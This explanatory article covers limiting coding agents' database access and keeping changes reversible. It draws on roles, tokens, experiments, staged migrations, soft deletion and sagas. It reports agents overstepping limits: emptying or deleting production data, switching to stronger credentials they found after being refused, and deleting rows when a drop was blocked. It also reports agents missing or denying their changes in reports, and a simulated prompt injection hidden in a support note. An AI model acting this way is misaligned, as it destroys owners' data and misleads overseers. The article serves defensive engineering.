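A database will reject a dangerous command if the agent's account doesn't have permission to run it, whatever is in the model's context and even if a tired reviewer approved the command. However, this protects only against the operations that somebody chose to withhold, and an agent can do a lot of damage with the ones that remain.

### Instructions and enforcement

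Instructions reach a model as text in its context. The model may follow an instruction, break it or never receive it. Enforcement happens outside the model, where an operating system, a database or another program blocks the action regardless of what the context contains.

Supabase, which hosted the website database that Claude Opus 5 emptied in July 2026, provides a server that connects coding agents to its databases. When a query returns data, the server adds text that discourages the model from obeying any commands hidden in the data. Supabase warns that this is "not foolproof". The server also has a read-only mode, which runs every query as a database user that can't write, so a `DELETE` returns an error and removes no rows.

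Instructions can work well when they don't conflict with the task. In one task in the multi-engine experiment by Kaya and colleagues, the user mentioned a code freeze and asked only for the number of cancelled orders. The agents changed nothing in any of 612 runs, but the task didn't require any changes. In Lee and colleagues' tests, where obeying a rule meant leaving the job unfinished, agents often broke rules they had just read.

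### Roles for reading, editing and owning

A database role is an identity with a set of permissions. In PostgreSQL, the role that creates a table normally owns it, and only the owner and superusers, who can do anything, can use the table until other roles are granted permission. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* lists reading, inserting, updating, deleting and truncating as separate permissions, so a role can have some without the others. The right to alter or drop a table comes with owning it. According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, nobody can grant that right by itself, though members of the owning role can inherit it.

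A team can therefore create different identities for different work:

| Identity | What it can do | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | `SELECT` | Investigating a fault, counting rows before a change |
| Editor | `SELECT`, `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` | Correcting data |
| Owner | Everything, including `ALTER TABLE` and `DROP TABLE` | Reviewed schema migrations |

These commands create an editor for a shop's orders:

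```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_editor LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON orders TO agent_editor;
```

If an agent connects as `agent_editor` and sends `DROP TABLE orders`, PostgreSQL returns an error. It also rejects the `ALTER TABLE` command that would round every order to whole numbers.

This separation fails if the agent uses the owner's account. When a project runs both its program and its migrations through one account, the account has to own the tables. An agent that connects through that account can drop all of them, even if its task is to correct one customer's address.

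The editor role also allows a lot of damage, because permission to delete covers every row in a table by default. An editor for the customers table could still delete all 48,210 customers whose source contains "test" when the developer meant to delete only 200. Likewise, permission to update orders would let an agent overwrite 40,000 delivery charges.

### Tokens and connectors

Many agents reach a database through a hosting company's service, where a token or connection setting determines what they can do. Supabase's server gives an agent access to every project in an organisation unless the user limits it to one. A separate read-only mode also turns off the tools for applying migrations, pausing projects and deleting database branches. Supabase's first recommendation is not to connect the server to production at all. It also recommends both settings, but the basic address in its instructions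 includes neither, although its dashboard can add them.

The server offers one tool for schema migrations and another for ordinary queries. According to the documentation, models "should" use the query tool for commands that don't change the schema. But that tool runs raw SQL, so this separation is mostly advisory unless read-only mode is on. Organisations that register their own application to connect to the server currently have to grant it write access to every available category of operation. Supabase plans to offer finer-grained permissions.

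PocketOS's token was not limited to one environment or to certain operations. These two limits protect against different mistakes. A token that works only in staging protects production from any command the agent runs with it, while a read-only token lets the agent inspect production without changing it.

### The gap between the task and the access

These limits apply to the login an agent uses, not to the agent itself. Suppose a developer connects an agent to a database in read-only mode, but a settings file in the project contains the database owner's password. An agent with a shell can use that password to open a second connection, which the read-only setting doesn't restrict. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, some agents used a stronger credential they had found, usually after the database refused their own.

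Salomon and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause with its tools, credentials and network access, except what its controls reliably block. They compare this with the agent's mandate, which is what the available evidence shows it was authorised to do. That evidence includes the user's request, company policies and approved exceptions. It may support an action or contradict it. If it does neither, somebody should review the action rather than assume it was a violation.

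In their view, a security team should treat a gap between mandate and authority as a vulnerability, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, when the gap outlasts a single session and affects work the team expects its agents to do. The gap must also allow a serious effect that exceeds the mandate, happens without a required check, or would leave too little evidence to investigate.

Salomon and colleagues give the example of two agents that dropped scratch tables in production. An alert for `DROP TABLE` would record two harmless events, and somebody would close them. The agents would keep the same access, and in the next task they might delete rows or change a setting, which the alert would miss. Salomon and colleagues recommend making production read-only by default, granting temporary extra rights when a task needs them, and requiring separate authorisation before any schema change. The team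 should then test whether the agents can still make such changes, because the alerts could stop for other reasons.

The argument is persuasive, but the paper reports no measurements. It also acknowledges that effective authority is hard to list when agents can discover new tools and credentials as they work. One of its untested predictions is that reducing an agent's authority, or adding an independent check, prevents more kinds of harm than a rule that matches one harmful command. Kaya and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared restricted roles with a list of blocked commands, and their results were mixed.

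### The same mistakes on four databases

In the November 2026 experiment, Kaya and colleagues tested whether the model, the controls in front of the database, or the database engine (the software that stores and manages the data) determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake. They registered their design and predictions before the main runs. They built an artificial shop with production and staging data, and marked every 50th production row as under a legal hold. They counted a run as a permanent loss if marked rows disappeared or changed without good reason and the available recovery methods could not restore them.

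In the first part, a script, not a model, made 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting far too many rows, or running a staging clean-up in production. One mistake did not apply to any of the four database engines, and SQLite could not run four others.

| Engine | Mistakes causing permanent loss without preparation | Mistakes causing permanent loss with a minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
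| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

Kaya and colleagues predicted that at least 30% of the mistakes would turn out differently on different engines, but only one of 21 did. It was a `DROP TABLE` followed by a rollback, which restored the table on only two of the four engines, PostgreSQL and SQLite. None of the engines can undo a committed mistake by default. The only mistakes that caused no loss on any engine were two that changed only permissions and a `DELETE` that the script rolled back.

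The last column shows that the vendors' basic backup recipes work, but real recoveries are harder. The backup was taken right after the data was loaded, and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake, so the test had no equivalent of the 300 orders that a shop's staff and customers had changed since the damage. On MySQL and MariaDB, a superuser account created by one of the mistakes also remained after the restore, because the backup contained the application's data but not the server's accounts.

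### Permissions against blocked commands

A blocklist searches each command's text for forbidden patterns before the command reaches the database. Kaya and colleagues wrote a strong version that first cleaned up comments and spacing, then looked for destructive forms such as `DROP` or an `UPDATE` with no `WHERE` clause. They compared it with a role like the editor above, which could change rows but not the schema. SQLite has no user accounts, so this comparison covers only the other three engines.

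| Kind of mistake | Cases with loss | Prevented by the role | Prevented by the list | Prevented by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass deletion | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Schema change | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table under a stronger identity | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Staging clean-up run on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
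| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Commands written to evade the list | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `DROP TABLE` that a rollback can't undo | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The list of blocking rules prevented 38 of the 53 losses and the role prevented 29, but the comparison is biased towards the list because the same people wrote the mistakes and the rules in the same week. Both of their mass updates lacked a `WHERE` clause, and one rule checked for that omission. The faulty clean-up of test accounts has a `WHERE` clause, so such a rule would not block it.

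The restricted role's clearest advantage was with schema changes. One mistake was to narrow a column's type, which can lose detail much as rounding 19.99 to 20 does. The list of destructive operations did not include this change. The role blocked it because it blocked every schema change, including any the user might want.

Neither control stopped the staging clean-up that ran on production, because the command was ordinary and the identity could write to both environments. A role with access only to staging would have stopped it, so for this mistake, limiting which environments an identity can reach matters more than limiting which commands it can run.

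Agents can also get around a blocked command without trying to evade anything. In a supplementary run, Kaya and colleagues tested Elasticsearch, a search engine that by default rejects commands to delete several indexes with one pattern such as `staging-*`. With default permissions, it rejected such commands in 13 trials, and in 12 of those the agent then deleted the same indexes by name. This did no harm because the task was to clean up staging, but an agent could get past a rule that protects production in the same way.

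### Live agents on nine databases

In the second part, agents did the work themselves. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials on nine engines with six small open models. Each agent could run statements, list the objects in the database and write a final report, but had no shell. The requests sounded ordinary, such as freeing disk space immediately or repairing a nightly report that a few bad orders had broken.

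Each engine had up to two setups. In the default setup, the agent used the account from the vendor's quick-start guide, often a superuser. In the least-privilege setup, it had a restricted role, based in nearly every case on the vendor's documentation. The table shows the share of trials with permanent loss for the four main models. Each setup had 432 trials, but the default figures exclude one ClickHouse trial.

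| Engine | Any marked rows: default | Any marked rows: least privilege | Original rows: default | Original rows: least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
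| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No accounts | 6.2% | No accounts |

The two pairs of columns differ because the shop kept a backup copy of its orders table in the production database. In 215 of the 392 default trials with permanent loss, agents lost only rows in that copy. Of these, 154 came from a request to remove everything the application did not use, which included a list of five tables to keep but left out the backup. The other 61 came from the request to free disk space, where a duplicate table is an obvious candidate for deletion.

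Losing a backup does no immediate harm, but it removes a way to recover from the next mistake. Kaya and colleagues advise keeping backups where the agent's identity has no access.

### Why the same policy worked on Valkey and failed on PostgreSQL

In Valkey, a key-value database, `FLUSHDB` empties one numbered database and `FLUSHALL` empties all of them. In the default setup, 48 trials lost original rows, mostly through commands like these, and 42 of the 48 came from two tasks about cleaning up staging. The restricted role could not run either command, and no trial with it lost original rows.

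Kafka, which stores messages in named topics, showed a similar pattern. Of its 14 losses of original data, 12 came from deleting topics or records, which the restricted role did not allow. In the other two, the agent wrote a newer record over a marked one. The restricted role still allowed this, so the drop to zero losses was partly luck.

On PostgreSQL, 21 trials lost original rows in each setup. The least-privilege role withheld `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE` but allowed `DELETE`, which agents used. Of the 21 losses under least privilege, 10 occurred in the task that asked agents to free disk space. In 6 of that task's 36 trials, PostgreSQL blocked the agent from dropping or truncating a table, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table. On MySQL, this happened in 8 of 36 trials.

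The other 11 losses came from a task in which a customer's support note contained a hidden instruction to delete every cancelled order. This was a simulated attack rather than an agent's own mistake, but the role failed for the same reason. Kaya and colleagues found that the restricted roles on MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse also left ways to delete or change rows.

Least privilege cut PostgreSQL's overall loss rate from 13.7% to 5.1%, mainly because agents could no longer drop the backup copy. It had little effect on ordinary work. Success on simple control tasks fell by at most 9 percentage points on any engine, and any of these differences could be due to chance. The experiment did not include a read-only role, or one that could update rows but not delete them. A read-only role would have prevented all 21 losses on PostgreSQL, but it would also have blocked any task that needed to change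 data.

Broad commands such as Valkey's `FLUSHDB` are especially worth withholding because even an agent that can't write precise commands can use them. On Kafka and Valkey, the models completed at most about a quarter of the simple control tasks but still caused permanent loss in 17% and 19% of the hazardous tasks, respectively. The rate was similar on PostgreSQL, at 20%, although the models handled the simple tasks well there.

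### Databases that keep an undo by default

In Cassandra's default setup, 14.4% of trials lost marked rows, but restoring snapshots reversed every loss. Cassandra takes these snapshots by default before it truncates or drops a table, so its rate of zero does not show that agents were more careful there. The restricted role did not stop agents from emptying tables, because Cassandra grants the right to truncate a table together with the right to change its rows. The one permanent loss occurred under this role and came from an `UPDATE`, for which Cassandra takes no snapshot.

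ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, and `UNDROP TABLE` can restore it during that time. This command and a similar one for detached tables reduced ClickHouse's default loss from 15.7% to 3.9%. Much of the remaining loss came from truncation and ordinary row deletion, for which ClickHouse has no documented undo.

Kaya and colleagues attempted these recoveries within seconds of the mistake, but a team that noticed a dropped ClickHouse table after ten minutes would be too late. The researchers added this test after seeing the first results, by replaying the agents' commands on fresh copies. The zero for Cassandra therefore comes from a later analysis, although the snapshot feature is well documented.

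Restoring the data also requires knowing what changed. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. Agents missed or denied the change in at least 4% of the reports they did write. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the database with an earlier state instead of relying on the agent's report.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

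The percentages are specific to this test, which ran models of 4 to 35 billion parameters on a single laptop and included no frontier model or commercial coding agent. The three sizes of Qwen model that Kaya and colleagues compared had similar rates of permanent loss in the default setup, between 10.8% and 12.7%, but the range of sizes is far too narrow to predict how a frontier model would behave. The explanation for PostgreSQL depends less on the model, because a role that permits `DELETE` permits a mistaken `DELETE` from any agent.

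Some choices in the test made particular engines look worse. On Valkey, production data was in database 0, where every connection starts. Of its 57 default losses, 23 happened because the agent ran `FLUSHDB` to clear staging without first switching databases, which emptied production instead. On MySQL, the test loaded the data with the binary log off and cleared the log before each trial. A real server with its full log might have been able to rebuild some of the lost data.

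The sample is also effectively smaller than 9,468 trials, because each engine had only 12 main tasks, each in three wordings, and different runs of the same task usually ended the same way. With so few independent tasks, the reduction in lost original rows was not statistically clear for any engine when Kaya and colleagues compared whole tasks. They also decided to count original rows separately only after seeing the results. On the measure they had registered in advance, least privilege reduced loss on six of eight engines.

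Four of the seven predictions failed. Two of the other three succeeded largely because of how the setups were defined. For example, a role with no right to change schemas was bound to prevent schema changes. The third prediction, that attempts at damage would vary more between engines than between models, held under the original count, but that count included deletions that users had asked for and missed some destructive commands. After corrections, the result was unclear for the hazardous tasks. For permanent loss, the model mattered about as much as the engine, with default rates from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models.

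The researchers make LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and disclosed that one possible result would match how one of their products enforces read-only access. They published their records and code, which makes the work easier to check, but they did not report a planned human audit of the scoring because they had not documented the audit well enough.

### How tight should permissions be?

The principle of least privilege gives an identity only the permissions its task needs, but a task may have more than one smallest set. For example, an agent that has to stop a shop from selling a discontinued product could delete the product's row, which needs `DELETE`, or mark the product as hidden, which needs `UPDATE`, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports this kind of ambiguity for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, an interface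 to Microsoft's online services, and 3.2% of tasks in Google's. Somebody therefore has to choose between the sets by considering which mistake would be easier to repair, which in the shop's case favours hiding the product.

Broad labels such as "write access" don't help much in choosing an agent's permissions. On Microsoft's scale, a permission that gives access to 355 operations has the same level as one that gives access to 11.

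Letting an agent choose how much power to use is risky. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether models choose the least powerful skill sufficient for a task. Ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often chose or used more power than they needed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should apply at several levels, including which tools an agent has, what it may pass to them and how much data they return. The faulty clean-up of test accounts shows why it matters to limit what an agent passes to a tool. The agent has a legitimate reason to use `DELETE`, but a wrong condition can delete the wrong rows. A database role can withhold the command, and a program between the agent and the database could also refuse any deletion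 of more than 200 customers.

Tighter limits also make agents less productive. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks with and without security restrictions typical of large companies. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could contact only approved network addresses and could write to only a few folders. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%.

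Seven of the tasks required something the policy prohibited, so part of the loss was unavoidable. None of the restrictions was a database role, so these figures don't predict the loss from read-only access to production.

The agents also learned of the restrictions only when commands failed. Most of the additional failures came from agents that kept working until time ran out or finished with a wrong answer. Listing the account's restrictions in the project's instructions might save some of that effort, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test this.

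## How do staged deployment and delayed deletion keep a way back?

Even a well-restricted agent can make mistakes with the permissions its work requires. Staged deployment and delayed deletion put time and a check between a change and the point where it becomes irreversible. Amazon calls hard-to-reverse choices "one-way doors" and tells its engineers to avoid them. A database team can't always avoid them, because it must eventually delete old data, but it can wait until it has good evidence that nobody needs the data.

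### Changing a column in seven steps

Expand and contract is a way to change a schema while old and new versions of a program are both running. The team adds the new structure beside the old one, moves the data and programs to it, and then removes the old structure. Barnett, in *Backward compatible database changes*, recommends it for any change to columns or tables that a live program already uses, because nobody can update a program and its database at exactly the same moment.

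Suppose the shop does want whole-number order amounts. Converting the `amount` column in place would permanently turn 19.99 into 20, so the shop adds a second column, `amount_whole`. The steps below follow Barnett's post and Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) and list the comparison as a separate step.

| Step | What a rollback costs |
|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `amount_whole` column | Dropping the empty column |
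| 2. Have the program write both columns | Reinstalling the old version, which finds `amount` complete |
| 3. Copy the old amounts in batches | Clearing the new column and copying again later |
| 4. Compare the two columns | Nothing, because this step only reads |
| 5. Have the program read `amount_whole` | Reading `amount` again, and refunding anyone charged a wrong amount |
| 6. Stop writing `amount`, and wait | Writing both again, and copying recent orders' amounts back into `amount` |
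| 7. Drop `amount` | **First irreversible step:** the old cents survive only in backups |

The program has to write to both columns on every server before the copying starts. If one server still runs the old version, it might change an order from 19.99 to 35.00 after the copy and leave 20 in the new column. Amazon checks every server at this point because many deployment tools can report success once a minimum number of servers have the change.

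Microsoft generally prefers to synchronize the columns in the program's code, but accepts a database trigger when several programs write to the table directly. A trigger is also the better choice if agents write to it directly, because their SQL bypasses the program's code. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues that agents often write to databases with code they use once and discard, so any lasting rule belongs in the database.

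Copying a million amounts with one `UPDATE` could hold locks for a long time and swell the log, so the shop copies them in batches:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET amount_whole = round(amount)
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 1000 AND amount_whole IS NULL;
```

An example in GitLab's *Batched background migrations* runs one batch every two minutes. At that pace, 1,000 batches of 1,000 orders take about 33 hours. GitLab's system also pauses a migration for ten minutes if the database shows signs of strain. Batches also limit the damage from a mistake, since someone can check the first 1,000 orders before the other 999,000 change.

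One query can do the comparison:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE amount_whole IS DISTINCT FROM round(amount);
```

A result of zero shows that every order has the right whole number, but not whether whole numbers are good enough for the tax report. Barnett calls this check the last chance to confirm that the new data is correct before users start to see it.

After step 5, a poorly written program can still destroy the cents two steps before the drop. Suppose a clerk corrects the address on an order for 19.99, and the program reads the amount as 20 and saves 20 to both columns, overwriting the original amount. To prevent this, the program must write to `amount` only when the amount itself has changed.

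In step 6, the team can safely return to the previous version of the program, which reads the new column. It can't safely return to the version before that, which reads `amount`, because that column is now missing values for recent orders. Amazon describes the same limit for changes of data format, where a team can roll back either of two phases but not both. Amazon usually waits a few days between the phases to make sure it won't need the earlier version. The rollback in step 6 is exact only if the shop now charges whole amounts. If it still charges 19.99 but stores 20, it doesn't record the cents of any new order.

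### Who still uses the old column?

Keeping the old column gives the team time to find other programs that read it, but waiting doesn't reveal them all. Microsoft treats the period after step 6 as a chance to see whether anything fails when the old values stop changing. A tax report that adds up `amount` wouldn't fail, because SQL's `sum` skips missing values, but its total would be too low.

To find programs that still read the column, Microsoft recommends searching the database's records of recent queries and asking the owners of reports and scheduled jobs. It advises against removing permission to read the column as a test, because any forgotten program that still reads it would break and cause an outage. Barnett suggests renaming the column before dropping it, which causes the same kind of outage but loses no data. It is probably safest to search first and rename afterwards. Few programs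 should still be reading the column by then, and restoring the old name quickly repairs any that break.

How long to wait before deleting old data depends on how often the least frequent job that reads it runs. In Barnett's example, the old table is deleted after a few days, which would be too soon for a quarterly report. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* removes a column over three releases, about a month apart in its example. The program ignores the column in the first release, the database drops it in the second, and developers remove the instruction to ignore it in the third. GitLab says it does this because a dropped column is difficult to roll back.

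### Releasing to a few users first

A canary release sends a small share of users to a new version of a program while everyone else stays on the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version that fails on 20% of requests receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. *Canary Release* (2014) explains that rolling back means sending those users to the old version again.

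Staged deployment works well for program code because two versions can run side by side. A shared database has only one `orders` table, so the shop can't convert the `amount` column for only 5% of its users. The new version can also write data that everyone else then reads. If it puts the wrong delivery charge on each order it handles, about 5% of new orders are wrong, and sending users back to the old version doesn't correct them. If it runs an `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause, a single request can damage every order. Google warns that a shared data store can also hide the problem, because the new version may harm both groups of users and leave no difference to detect.

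A team can still use a canary for the steps that change only the program, because expand and contract keeps the database usable by both the old and new versions. Microsoft recommends a canary for step 5, when reads move to the new column. A company with a separate database for each region can also change the schema in one region first.

Some teams instead run two complete copies of a program and switch all users from one to the other, a method called blue-green deployment. Switching back takes moments, but, as freeCodeCamp points out, it doesn't help if the new copy has written data to the shared database in a form the old one can't read.

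A team can also test rolling back a change before deploying it to production. Amazon installs the change on about half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then removes it in the same stages, with realistic traffic throughout. One of its earlier test environments had only one server for each service, so two versions never ran together there, and a fault reached production as a result.

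### Marking rows instead of deleting them

With soft deletion, a program marks a row as deleted and leaves it in the table. The faulty clean-up of test accounts would then look like this:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now()
WHERE signup_source LIKE '%test%' AND deleted_at IS NULL;
```

The command still marks 48,210 customers for deletion instead of 200, and those who joined through the contest can't use their accounts for a while. But their details and orders are intact, and a second `UPDATE` can clear the mark. A scheduled job permanently deletes marked rows after a set period.

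Google's *Data Integrity* lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays before permanent deletion. In Google's experience, people report or detect most data problems and account hijackings within 60 days. But in a study of 19 recovery efforts at Google, the most difficult involved slow corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty code went live.

Soft deletion doesn't protect data if an agent can still run an ordinary `DELETE`. Google found that its worst sudden deletions came from developers who were working on deletion code in a system they didn't know well, and an agent in a new session is in a similar position. Google recommends making soft deletion hard to bypass. The shop could do this by giving the agent a role that can update `deleted_at` but can't delete rows.

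The storage provider can add a second delay, which Google calls lazy deletion. The data disappears from the customer's program immediately, but the provider keeps it for up to a few weeks. Version history is a weaker substitute because some systems delete an item's history along with the item.

### Railway's 48 hours

Railway already had a delay of this kind when PocketOS's agent deleted its production volume. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explained what happened when someone deleted a volume in the company's dashboard:

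1. Railway checked that the user was an administrator, and asked for a second login factor if the account had one.
2. It scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators.
3. If someone cancelled in time, it restored the volume.
4. If nobody did, it destroyed the data on the disk.

If the process failed before it finished, Railway cleared the scheduled deletion and reported the error. But the function shown in the post deleted a volume immediately unless the request asked for a delay and included the user and the change it belonged to. A safer function would delay every deletion by default and require special permission to skip the delay.

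PocketOS's agent used the programming interface, where deletions had no delay. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface and also begun to delay the deletion of backups. These changes would probably have been enough for PocketOS, where the loss was discovered within a day.

The delay might not be enough next time. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody is working that weekend, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before the administrators read the email on Monday. The delay also covers only whole volumes, so it does not protect against a `DROP TABLE` that an agent sends to a database inside one.

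### Deletion protection and separate backups

Deletion protection is a setting that prevents something from being deleted until somebody turns the setting off. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers place a lien on a project to block its deletion. Such protection stops a command like `terraform destroy` from removing a database as one item on a long list. However, if the agent's own account can turn the protection off, the agent may do that and try again, so a different account should control the setting.

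Google Cloud recommends backing up critical data to a different project, so that a deletion in the first project doesn't affect the copies. The copies should also have a different owner, so that no credential the agent might find in production can delete them. The backup program only needs permission to read production and add new copies. If it isn't allowed to delete old copies, a bug in the program can't erase them.

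### What keeping a way back costs

Deleted data still takes up space while it is kept for recovery. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes a service that keeps deleted files for seven days by default and charges the normal storage price for them. An organisation that deletes 10 GB a day would pay to store 70 GB of deleted data at any time, or 600 GB if it kept deleted files for 60 days. Google Cloud therefore suggests weighing the cost against the value of the data, taking into account any other copies.

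During an expand-and-contract change, developers have to keep the same data in two forms, and any code that updates only one of them introduces an error. The last step, removing the old form, is also easy to neglect because the program works without it. Abandoned columns then accumulate, and later developers can't tell which ones matter. GitLab guards against this by requiring a release number and a date in the code for every column the program is set to ignore.

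The law requires some data to be deleted. InfoQ (2025) reports that Netflix's engineers fear destroying something critical, but also face legal risk if they keep personal data under rules such as GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If a customer asks the shop to erase their details, setting `deleted_at` leaves the name and address in the table. The shop needs a firm date for the permanent deletion. It also needs a list of erased customers that survives a restore, or recovering last week's backup will bring their details back.

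### Migrations that outlast a session

The shop's migration may take months, while an agent's session may last only a few hours. Suppose a new session starts during the wait in step 6, and a developer asks the agent to remove redundant columns. Dropping `amount` would remove the way back if done now rather than in a month, but the column may seem redundant because the program uses only one of the table's two amount columns. During step 3, the agent might make the opposite mistake and drop the half-filled `amount_whole`.

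To prevent this, somebody has to record the current stage where the next session will read it, for example in a file. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a system that keeps the state of a team of Claude Code agents in files so that a new session can rebuild the team after an interruption.

However, a file can become outdated when the system it describes changes. For example, a note that reads "copying in progress" is wrong once the copying has finished. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that storing an agent's history was not enough in long coding tasks, and that the memory also had to be tied to the current state of the code.

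The database is a better place for the record, because every session and colleague works with the same one. GitLab keeps the progress of each long copying job in a database table. A later script checks that the job has finished before swapping the old and new columns, and stops with an error if it hasn't. GitLab tells developers not to assume the copying is complete just because a new release has come out.

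Even this record can become wrong. GitLab mentions a data cleanup migration that had to run again because part of the program had bypassed the new rules. The shop should therefore repeat the comparison immediately before step 5, and check immediately before step 7 that every order has a whole amount.

In PostgreSQL, the team can also attach a comment to the column itself:

```sql
COMMENT ON COLUMN orders.amount IS
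  'Replaced by amount_whole. Kept for rollback; do not drop before 1 March 2027.';
```

An agent that inspects the table's comments will find the warning even if its instructions don't mention the migration. The comment can't block a `DROP COLUMN`, so the agent's role should not own the table, and a person should approve the last step separately.

The wording of the request also matters. An agent told to "finish the migration" in one session can do so only by skipping the wait, and agents in Lee and colleagues' tests broke more rules when told to see a task through. An agent asked to copy the old amounts and report the comparison can finish in one session without skipping the wait.

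## Can an agent's whole task be committed or undone as one unit?

The shop's migration took place inside one database, but a coding agent may have to change several systems to complete a single request. Suppose the shop wants to raise a product's price from $20 to $25. The agent has to update the database, edit a price list in the website's code, and change the listing on an outside marketplace. If the marketplace rejects the new price, `ROLLBACK` can't undo the database change, which has already committed, and it doesn't cover the other two systems.

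The agent can undo its change in each system separately, by updating the price again and reversing the edit in Git. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking State Footprints* that the hard part is returning all the systems to the same point in the task. The agent could hold a database transaction open until the marketplace replies, but the product's row would stay locked in the meantime, and some agent tasks take hours.

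### Undoing the steps in reverse

Long transactions caused this problem well before agents existed. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to language models and write a saga as

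T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁. For the price change, the pairs might be:

| | Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set the price in the database to $25 | Set it back to $20 |
| 2 | Publish the new price list on the website | Publish the old list again |
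| 3 | Raise the price on the marketplace | Lower it again |

If the marketplace rejects the new price, the system runs T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁. It skips C₃ because T₃ changed nothing. If the marketplace doesn't reply, the system has to look up the listing first, because the new price may have taken effect.

Some steps, such as emailing customers about the new price, have no good compensating action. These are safest left until last, when no later step can fail.

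A saga avoids long locks by letting other people see a half-finished task. Anyone who bought the product between T₁ and C₁ paid $25, and restoring the old price doesn't refund them.

### When other people have acted on the change

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, examined what should happen to work that relied on a change before somebody reversed it. One option is to undo that work too, along with anything that relied on it, but the undoing can spread uncontrollably. Compensation instead leaves that work in place, but guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the change.

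One example is a customer who returns goods to a store. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The store's policy has to determine whether the customer gets a refund or store credit and whether to cancel the supplier order, because neither can be determined from the old data.

Some compensating actions are better than others at preserving changes made after the original action. Suppose an agent mistakenly subtracts 10 from a stock count of 100, and customers then buy 3 units, leaving a count of 87. Setting the count back to 100 would erase the three sales, whereas adding 10 would give the correct count of 97.

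Adding 10 works because it commutes with the sales, meaning that the result is the same in either order. Let T be the mistake, D everyone else's later changes, and C the compensating action, listed in the order they happen. If C exactly cancels T and also commutes with D, then

T, D, C ≡ T, C, D ≡ D

Correcting a wrong count has the same result as if the mistake had never happened, but only if nobody has reacted to the wrong number. If the mistake makes a product appear sold out, correcting the count doesn't bring back the customers who left.

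### Who writes the undo step?

"Set the count to 100" and "add 10" look equally good when an agent plans its task, so a model can easily choose the wrong one. Three recent systems divide this work differently. SagaLLM coordinates several agents that plan and carry out a task such as booking a trip. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud systems. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks the actions of customer service agents.

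| System | Source of the undo step | When the system checks or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A model writes it while planning the task | It runs if a later step fails |
| STRATUS | Software records the earlier state | It must exist before the action, and runs if the repair makes things worse |
| POLAR | A person writes rules for each tool | POLAR looks for it before the action but never runs it |

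A model can write a compensating action for a situation that no developer anticipated, but it may make the same mistake in the undo step as in the original step. It can also lose track of what has already happened. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a traffic jam at 13:00 disrupted the plans for collecting wedding guests. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver about to leave for the airport, although under the original schedule he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions outside the model to prevent such errors. Chang and Geng report that it handled the traffic jam correctly, but they tested it on only four scheduling problems, none of which involved restoring a real database.

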